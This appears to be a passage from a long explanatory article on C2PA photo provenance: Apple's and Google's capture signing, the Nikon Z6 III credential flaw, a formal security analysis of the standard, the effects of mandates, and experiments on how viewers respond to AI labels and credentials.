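Apple's Reference Image leaves less opportunity to alter a picture between the sensor and the signature. Apple argues that if a camera signs only after its software processes the picture, an attacker can feed in false pixel data first or take over the operating system and change the picture. Signing only the raw sensor data isn't enough either, because the data needs a lot of processing before anyone can view it. Apple therefore splits the work into two phases.

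In the first phase, the phone produces the "digital negative". It restarts the camera sensor in a special mode that prevents the sensor's own firmware from changing the pixel data, and the sensor signs that data immediately after capture. Gregory explains that each sensor generates its own signing key on the production line and never releases the private half. A separate security chip signs the few facts that come from outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom.

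The negative also contains two signed timestamps from Apple, one from before the capture and one from after. The phone requests a timestamp every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest one, then requests another after the capture. If the resident's phone received one at 3:02, before the picture, and another at 3:14, after it, the picture was taken in those 12 minutes. If the phone was offline all day, the timestamps could only show that the picture was taken that day. This method is less precise than Google's clock but does not depend on any clock in the phone.

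In the second phase, Apple's servers confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together before turning the negative into a viewable picture. Someone who took over the phone's operating system would therefore not control the original signature or the processing.

Apple also has a fallback if this fails. An AI model checks the raw data for the physical characteristics that Apple's sensors should produce, and the system keeps a running score for each sensor. If a series of pictures drifts too far from the expected characteristics, Apple can revoke every picture from that sensor, which Google's design does not allow. Apple says it can do this without exposing the photographer's identity.

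The scoring is probabilistic, so it can be wrong. Apple keeps the model private so that forgers cannot study it, but this also prevents outsiders from measuring its error rate. If 20 million people used the mode and Apple wrongly flagged one sensor in 100,000, 200 honest photographers would lose the proof on all their reference images.

Gregory considers Apple's capture method the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality. But the design became public only in September 2026, so attackers have had much less time with it than with Android.

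### A photograph of a screen

A forger can also display a fake picture of the flood on a good monitor and photograph the monitor. Neither Google's checks nor Apple's signature on the raw data addresses this, because the device is working normally. Better device security may make the trick more common. Before Apple's launch, Buchanan suspected that the company's control over both hardware and software would push forgers toward photographing screens.

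Sony's cameras record depth information when they take a picture, and its checking service uses this to judge whether the camera faced a three-dimensional scene or a flat display. In the flooded street, a lamppost should be nearer to the camera than the houses, while every part of a monitor is at roughly the same distance.

The check makes the simplest version of the trick harder, but it cannot settle every case. A genuine photograph of something flat, such as a leaked memo on a table, a mural or a poster, could look suspicious. A distant landscape may also show little difference in depth. A platform that reads only the C2PA record may not get the result from Sony's service.

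According to Gregory, the apps that human rights workers and journalists use for trusted capture have checked for photographed screens for some time. He notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis does the same. The analysis might catch some pictures of screens anyway, but photographing a screen still produces real sensor data, which is what the model checks for.

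### When a Nikon signed an AI picture

In 2025, Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6 III, an enthusiast camera. In early September, a Z6 III owner named Adam Horshack showed, without breaking the cryptography, that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. The flaw was in the mode that merges several exposures into one picture. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, the camera signed a merged picture even when part of it came from a different camera that did not support C2PA.

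Nikon suspended its authentication service on September 5. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) quotes the company's notice, which confirmed an issue without describing it. Horshack then got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture as its own, and checking software accepted it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows the picture, a pug flying a plane.

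This was a more serious failure than the one in the first demonstration. The picture of the pug would not fool viewers, but the same flaw could have put a valid credential on a believable fake picture of a flood.

Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon revoked every C2PA certificate it had issued. That was probably the only safe choice, because a forgery's signature looked the same as a genuine picture's. But Nikon also withdrew its backing for the signatures on every genuine photograph that Nikon owners had signed.

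Nikon controlled only its own checking service, and heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites went on accepting the forgeries. Researchers studying the C2PA standard later used Horshack's picture as a test case.

### What an independent analysis of the standard found

In April 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues, a team that includes researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County and the US National Security Agency, published an analysis of version 2.2 of the C2PA specifications, several checking tools and an early version of the conformance program. They also formally analyzed the standard's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe the exchange between the parties precisely enough for software to work through the ways it could go, including those where an attacker interferes. This can reveal attacks that ordinary testing misses because nobody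 thought to try them.

The researchers tested C2PA against two goals it claims and three more they consider essential for any such system, and found that it meets none of the five.

| Goal | Claimed by C2PA? | What undermines it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers detect changes to the record | Yes | Checkers may accept signatures made with a key that an attacker has compromised |
| Checkers detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | The same problem |
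| The camera and the checker agree on the timestamp | No | An attacker can replace the timestamp without detection |
| Approved checkers agree on whether a record is valid | No | Approved checkers sometimes contradict one another |
| Checkers detect changes to any part of the file | No | The standard lets a signer leave some parts unprotected |

A goal counts as unmet if an attacker can defeat it in some realistic situation, so the table does not show how often C2PA fails in everyday use. The researchers describe the underlying cryptography as "battle tested", but they criticize how the standard combines the pieces and what it leaves optional.

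The most damaging finding is that C2PA does not require checkers to find out whether an authority has revoked a certificate. This is partly to protect privacy, because if a checker asks the authority about one certificate, the authority can learn that somebody is looking at that picture. Golaszewski and colleagues prefer revocation lists, which a checker can download in full without revealing which picture it is checking, but C2PA forbids them. Lists might become very long for a service like Google's, which issues a certificate for every picture.

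C2PA's security guidance for version 2.0 offers a different solution, in which the signer obtains the certificate's status when it signs the picture, so the checker doesn't have to ask for it later. This protects the viewer's privacy and helps when the checker is offline. It would not have helped with the Nikon, because the certificate was still good when the camera signed the pug, and only a check made after Nikon discovered the problem could have revealed it.

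The researchers date the revocation of that camera's certificate to November 2025. When they checked Horshack's picture months later, Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while another approved checker, Verifieddit, correctly reported it as invalid. An editor's conclusion would therefore have depended on which website they used. Neither site mentioned the revocation.

The signed record contains no reference to the timestamp, which is added afterward, so somebody can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature. C2PA keeps a list of trusted time-stamping authorities (C2PA, 2025), and an honest authority should issue only the current time, so a replacement would normally be later than the original. If the checker displayed the new date prominently, a picture of last year's flood could look like one of this week's. A date that the phone had included in the signed record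 would still contradict the new one, but a viewer would have to notice.

Golaszewski and colleagues also changed a Pixel 10 Pro picture's location data, which the phone leaves unsigned. ProofMode's approved checker did not detect the change and displayed the false location. The researchers suggest additional signatures, which would let people remove private details but not forge them.

Expiry causes the opposite error, in which a genuine picture loses its proof, as the Arizona picture did when it stopped validating within a year. Federal rules require officials to keep election records for 22 months, and the researchers cite requirements of about two years for some financial records and political advertisements. A credential that fails after 12 months is of little use for any of these. According to C2PA's guidance, checkers can validate records indefinitely, even after certificates expire,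 but this relies on a valid timestamp.

Finally, the researchers object that the conformance program relies largely on companies' reports about their own products, without examining how the products work or reading their source code. If that remains true, an assurance level is better evidence of what a company intended to build than of how well the product would resist an attack.

C2PA has responded to the analysis mainly by changing the standard. Version 2.3, from January 2026, includes some of the researchers' suggestions, as does the Pixel 10 Pro. But the researchers write that version 2.4, released in the same month as their paper, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They want C2PA to require revocation checks, tie timestamps securely to the content, and have independent experts audit approved products. Until then, they advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence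 or financial disclosures.

### Checking the picture against its record

A valid record can also be false because the signer left something out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 pictures with AI and added an invisible watermark to each, marking it as synthetic. They then attached records that described ordinary editing and did not mention AI. Software that checked only the record found a valid signature, and software that checked only the pixels found an AI watermark.

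The researchers built a checker that reads both the credential and the watermark and looks for contradictions. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including images that had been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The results support giving an AI label priority over a capture credential, and show that a checker has to look for watermarks even when the credential appears complete.

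Their certificates were homemade, so a C2PA checker would have rated the records Valid but not Trusted. The method also depends on the AI picture having a watermark that the checker can read. If a forger removes the watermark or uses a generator that doesn't add one, there is no contradiction to find.

### What a mandate would add

If nothing else changed, requiring signatures would make a credential more reliable, because more genuine pictures would have one. Suppose a viewer sees 100,000 pictures, of which 20,000 are AI-generated. The table uses the estimated coverage at the end of 2026 and the illustrative figure for mid-2030. The values of f are guesses.

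| Coverage (c) | False-credential rate (f) | Genuine pictures with a credential | AI-generated pictures with a credential | AI share of the authentic class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 240 | 20 | 7.7% |
| 0.126 | 0.001 | 10,080 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.126 | 0.01 | 10,080 | 200 | 1.9% |
| 0.126 | 0.05 | 10,080 | 1,000 | 9.0% |

Coverage rises 42-fold after the first row, so f could rise up to 42-fold before a credential became less reliable than it was in that row. But the average doesn't show which pictures get the false credentials. If 5,000 of the AI-generated pictures were meant to deceive and all 1,000 false credentials in the last row were on them, one in five of the deceptive pictures would count as authentic.

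A mandate could raise f by bringing in manufacturers that have little money or expertise for security. Forgers can buy the weakest device that checkers accept instead of attacking a typical one. Suppose each model has a 1 percent chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year, independently of the others. With five signing models on the market, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 5 percent. With 200 models, it is about 87 percent. In reality, many phones share the same software, so there would be fewer flaws, but each would affect more phones.

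Checkers could defend themselves by accepting only devices with a high assurance level, or by showing the level to viewers. Young and colleagues suggest that tools find ways to keep people from relying too heavily on low-security records, but they note that C2PA had not yet issued guidance on displaying the levels. Platforms may each choose a different approach.

Excluding weak devices would also reduce coverage. If 40 percent of the signed pictures in the 2030 example came from weak devices and platforms ignored those signatures, c would fall from 0.126 to about 0.076. Most of the people affected would probably own cheap phones, and their pictures would fall into the unknown class even though their phones complied with the law.

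The same thing could happen to people who already had working credentials. Suppose researchers find a flaw in a phone with five million owners who each take 2,000 pictures a year. After two years, the phones have signed 20 billion pictures. If the authority revokes the model's certificates, a checker that looks for revocations will reject all of those pictures, genuine or not. A platform that hides invalid records will show them as unsigned. A checker that skips the revocation check will still mark them all as authentic, including the forgeries.

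If this model accounted for a tenth of all signed pictures, coverage c would fall only from 0.126 to 0.113 overall, but to zero for the model's owners. A bystander who had filmed a shooting with that phone could lose the proof that the video was authentic just before a trial. Updating the phone would not restore it, because the shooting could not be filmed again.

C2PA's guidance allows a less drastic option, which is to use timestamps to revoke only some of a certificate's signatures. The authority could keep everything the phones signed before the flaw became public, but somebody may have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. An earlier cutoff would reject more genuine pictures, and a later one would accept more forgeries. Checkers would also have to read the right timestamp, which Golaszewski and colleagues found that attackers can replace. If someone attached a later timestamp to a copy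 of a genuine picture, the copy could be dated after the cutoff and rejected.

When one phone has been tampered with, Apple can revoke its sensor alone, which avoids most of this collateral damage. This would not help much if the sensor's design were flawed, since every phone would then be suspect.

A law could require a minimum level of protection, security updates for several years after sale, and a plan for revoking certificates without invalidating the signature on every old picture. AB 853 requires none of these. Adding them would raise the cost most for the cheapest devices, which are the ones a mandate is supposed to reach.

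## How viewers read pictures with and without credentials

Most people scrolling past a picture of a flooded street will draw a quick conclusion from whether it carries a mark, without estimating coverage or the false-credential rate. They may trust an unmarked fake too much where platforms mark only AI-generated pictures, and distrust an unmarked genuine picture where platforms mark camera pictures. Researchers have measured the misplaced trust several times but have only indirect evidence about the misplaced distrust.

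### When only suspect items carry a mark

The misplaced trust is an example of the implied truth effect, which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues identified in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) by putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false news headlines. A reader who sees no warning cannot tell whether fact-checkers skipped the headline or checked it and found it true. In the researchers' mathematical model, the second possibility leads a reader who reasons correctly to believe the headline slightly more. David Rand, one of the researchers, calls the effect "actually perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*.

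In a 2017 experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them true. One group saw no warnings. The other saw a tag that Facebook had introduced, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, tagged false headlines averaged 0.187 and untagged ones 0.229. True headlines, which were never tagged, averaged 0.530 without warnings and 0.542 with them.

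These changes are small, perhaps because many people missed the tag. In 2019 the researchers stamped "FALSE" in red across the picture above the headline. They asked 1,568 people who share political content online whether they would consider sharing each story. Everyone saw 16 true and 16 false headlines. One group saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false ones, and another also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the true ones. The table gives the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

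| Headline | No tags | "FALSE" tags only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, with a tag | – | 16.1 | 13.7 |
| False, without a tag | 29.8 | 36.2 | 26.9 |
| True, without a tag | 40.9 | 44.5 | 35.2 |
| True, with a tag | – | – | 46.0 |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" tags, 16 of the 20 untagged headlines were true. That is 80 percent, compared with 50 percent of all headlines, so participants were right to trust the untagged ones more. But they could not tell which four were false, so those four gained trust too. The instructions explained that unchecked headlines would have no tag, yet 38.3 percent of this group said afterward that fact-checkers had verified the untagged ones.

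In this experiment, a "FALSE" tag cut willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of a tag raised it by 6.4. At those rates, tagging fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. Pennycook and colleagues add that a missing tag may have less effect when readers believe that most headlines are unchecked.

Platforms also leave many AI pictures unlabeled. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which the platforms labeled 61 percent of test uploads that carried standard AI-provenance signals. They had labeled only 33 percent of a sample of deepfakes that experts had identified in high-risk contexts, where viewers most need a warning.

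In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested whether the effect also occurs with pictures. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts. Six contained AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, most of them political, and six contained real photographs from news outlets. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI pictures were labeled, "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the events in each picture had happened.

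Both labels lowered the perceived authenticity of labeled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations, while unlabeled pictures were rated roughly 0.05 standard deviations more authentic. Some increase was reasonable, since two-thirds of the unlabeled pictures were real, compared with half of all the pictures. An increase this small would hardly matter for one picture. But the participants, whose average age was 31, saw only 12 posts, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect grows or fades when people see labels every day.

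### When viewers treat an AI label as a fact-check

An AI label describes how a picture was made, not whether its caption is true. For example, a newspaper might illustrate a real flood with an AI-generated image. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people distinguish between the two.

In April 2025 researchers asked 1,354 people, about half in the United States and half in the European Union, to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Each post paired a human-made or AI-generated picture with a true or false claim, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-Generated" on every AI picture. For a third group, the researchers deliberately mislabeled one in three posts.

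They considered two main ways labels might work. Labels might remind people to think about whether a post is true, which would improve their judgments. Or people might take the label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". The results fit the second explanation.

| Picture | Claim | Effect of labels on judgments of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More people correctly rejected it |
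| AI-generated | True | Fewer people correctly believed it |
| Human-made | False | Fewer people correctly rejected it |
| Human-made | True | No clear change |

The benefit was modest. Participants correctly rejected a false claim with an AI picture 84.9 percent of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1 percent when it was not. Overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels. On a standard measure of that ability, where 0 means guessing, they scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

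In the experiment, labels were useless for judging claims, because half of the claims with AI pictures were true. Participants had no way to know this. Treating an AI label as a sign that a claim is false may work better outside the experiment, since few news organizations illustrate stories with realistic AI images. The researchers also had to rewrite originally false captions for the six AI posts with true claims, which may have made those posts look odd.

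Labels on other posts made people more likely to fall for human-made pictures with false claims, which is the most troubling result for a labeling policy. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed the platform was labeling everything false, or that the labels drew their attention toward AI and away from older kinds of deception. A capture credential, which the researchers did not test, might make this worse by putting a positive mark on a real photograph with a false caption.

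Participants relied on the labels without fully trusting them. In the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3 percent said they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures, and 48.9 percent thought some human-made pictures were labeled. Both impressions were wrong, although the wording of the questions may have encouraged them. In the two groups that saw labels, 75.7 percent still wanted them on real platforms.

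### When real items carry the mark

The headline experiment also gives a first hint about certifying real content. Rand presents "TRUE" tags as the solution to the implied truth effect, because a reader then knows that an untagged story "simply hasn't been checked." The tags removed the advantage of untagged false headlines, but they also lowered willingness to share untagged true headlines to 35.2 percent, 5.7 points lower than when no headline had a tag.

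Participants marked untagged headlines down even though a missing tag gave no information about accuracy. When both kinds of tag were in use, four untagged headlines were true and four were false, the same proportion as in the whole set. Participants may have worried about what their friends would think if they shared an unverified story, which would affect sharing more than belief. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between reducing belief in false headlines and undermining belief in true ones.

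A Content Credential gives the history of a picture or video, rather than a verdict like a "TRUE" tag. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to such a history in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain an imitation Twitter feed of nine posts, seven with images and two with videos. Each person saw the posts twice, first without provenance information and then with an icon on each picture or video that opened a panel showing who had signed it, when, and what edits they had made. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each item and how much they agreed with a claim about it.

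The panels lowered viewers' trust in deceptive composites (pictures made from two or more others) by 0.65 to 0.75 points, probably because the panels showed the original pictures.

About half of the participants saw feeds in which some records were defective. The interface marked a record "incomplete" if somebody had edited the file in a program that did not support C2PA, and "invalid" if somebody had tampered with the record. The researchers did not explain the terms beforehand, because platforms often introduce new labels without explanation. The table shows how ratings changed between the rounds for true and false claims about the posts.

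| State of the record | Trust, true claim | Agreement, true claim | Trust, false claim | Agreement, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

Incomplete and invalid records made people more skeptical of false claims, which is useful, but also of true ones. An incomplete record may mean only that a photographer cropped the picture in an old program. Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the reliability of the record with that of the picture.

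The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. The same posts always had the same defects, and trust in a trusted news photograph can fall further than trust in a doubtful one. Every participant also saw the plain feed first, and no comparison group saw it twice.

Viewers also trusted posts with normal records 0.08 points more in feeds that contained defective records than they trusted the same posts in feeds where every record was normal. The effect is small, but it suggests that viewers judge a mark partly by comparing it with the marks around it. The experiment does not show how they would judge a picture with no mark, because every post in the second round had a record.

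### The experiment that is missing

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran a larger and more recent experiment, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, with 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway in late 2024. Each person saw previews of three articles from a widely trusted news outlet and three from a less trusted one. The pictures had either no credential, a small Content Credentials logo, a short list of facts such as the photographer and date, or a full panel with verification details and edits. Credentials made the pictures seem more credible and raised trust in the outlets.

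This is good evidence that readers like credentials on news photographs, but weaker evidence on whether they trusted unmarked pictures less as a result. The researchers assigned most participants a different level of detail for each outlet, so most people who judged unmarked pictures judged marked ones too. The difference could reflect more trust in marked pictures, less trust in unmarked ones, or both. The researchers also left out AI-generated pictures, so the experiment cannot show whether credentials help people tell real pictures from fakes.

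In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they viewed real and AI-generated faces. Each face was labelled "Made by a human", "Made with AI" or not at all, and some labels were wrong. Brain responses varied with the label but did not clearly differ between real and generated faces. If viewers get so little help from the picture itself, a wrong label will be hard to notice. These measurements do not show how much people trusted the unlabelled faces.

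No published experiment appears to have tested an explicit notice that a picture has no credential. Nor does any seem to have isolated what badges on some camera pictures do to the genuine pictures beside them. An experiment could do both by showing randomly assigned groups the same mixture of real and AI-generated pictures, with different marks:

- no marks at all
- AI labels on some of the AI-generated pictures
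- "captured with a camera" badges on some of the real ones
- both AI labels and camera badges, as California's rules would produce
- camera badges, plus the words "no credential found" on every unmarked picture
- the same notice with an added sentence explaining that most genuine pictures have no credential

The researchers would choose at random which pictures received badges, so that some people in every group saw each genuine photograph without one. If people believed the same unmarked photograph less when other pictures had badges, the badges would be the cause. In the groups that saw badges, the researchers should also vary the share of genuine pictures that had one, perhaps 5, 50 or 95 percent. Participants should answer separately whether a camera recorded the scene and whether the caption is true, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed how easily people confuse the two.

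The design would also let researchers distinguish reasonable doubt from excessive doubt, which earlier experiments mostly could not. If one picture in five is AI-generated, half of the genuine ones have badges and no AI picture has a mark, then an unmarked picture has a 33 percent chance of being AI-generated. Participants who knew those figures would be right to raise their average estimate of that chance from 20 to about 33 percent. If they raised it to 60 percent, the badges would be harming honest photographers whose pictures lack them.

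Such an experiment would need about 5,400 people per group, if each person rated one picture, to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Pawelczyk and colleagues found. The number would be smaller if each person rated many pictures. Running the experiment for weeks would also help, because people may stop noticing badges or learn what they mean.

Platforms could most easily study how viewers read credentials, although Pennycook and colleagues complain that Facebook has made it extremely difficult for academics to run studies there. Young and colleagues at Microsoft want C2PA to base its display practices on research. But large platforms will probably have to choose the wording they use to comply with California's rules before the results exist.

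### Genuine pictures that people already doubt

Some viewers doubt real pictures even when no badge prompts them to. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a review of 67 papers that found people are more likely to doubt true news than to believe false news, and their own participants tended to do the same. They also cite two experiments in which warnings about deepfakes made viewers more skeptical of videos in general, including real ones, because they could not tell which were fake.

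Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, measured how this doubt can hurt a news outlet. They showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Some of the photographs had a credit, and some of the AI images had a label. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little. But many people believed the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who thought they had seen an AI image showed about 10 percentage points less demand for the newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was real.

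The researchers randomized the pictures but not viewers' beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its photograph. Participants also had trouble remembering where the picture had come from. A capture credential will not protect a photographer if readers don't notice or remember it.

Outside experiments, people have dismissed genuine footage out of suspicion, as with the Alex Pretti video, and out of self-interest, as with the pictures from Catalonia. A capture credential might have persuaded some of the people who doubted the video, if the video had kept one. It would probably have done less to stop the Spanish foreign minister from dismissing the pictures, since he did not need to show that any particular one was fake.

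Platform labels have also cast doubt on honest work. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their images. One group interviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues feared that similar mistakes with historical photographs could lead people to question whether events such as the Holocaust happened.

People who have a single picture and nobody to back it up are the most vulnerable to this doubt. A news agency whose photograph is doubted can produce the original file, other frames and a photographer with a reputation. The resident who photographed the flood may have only the copy on an old phone. Ordinary-looking footage has a further disadvantage. LeeYouk argues that spectacular AI images of war and disaster raise people's expectations of what suffering looks like, so authentic pictures seem less extraordinary and viewers underestimate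 real events.

A preference for credentials would further burden people who cannot sign their pictures or are afraid to. WITNESS warns that if platforms start to require provenance data, people who criticize the powerful may have to choose between visibility and safety. If an activist leaves out this data for protection, some viewers may doubt the footage because they think it looks like AI, and others because they think an honest person would have signed it.
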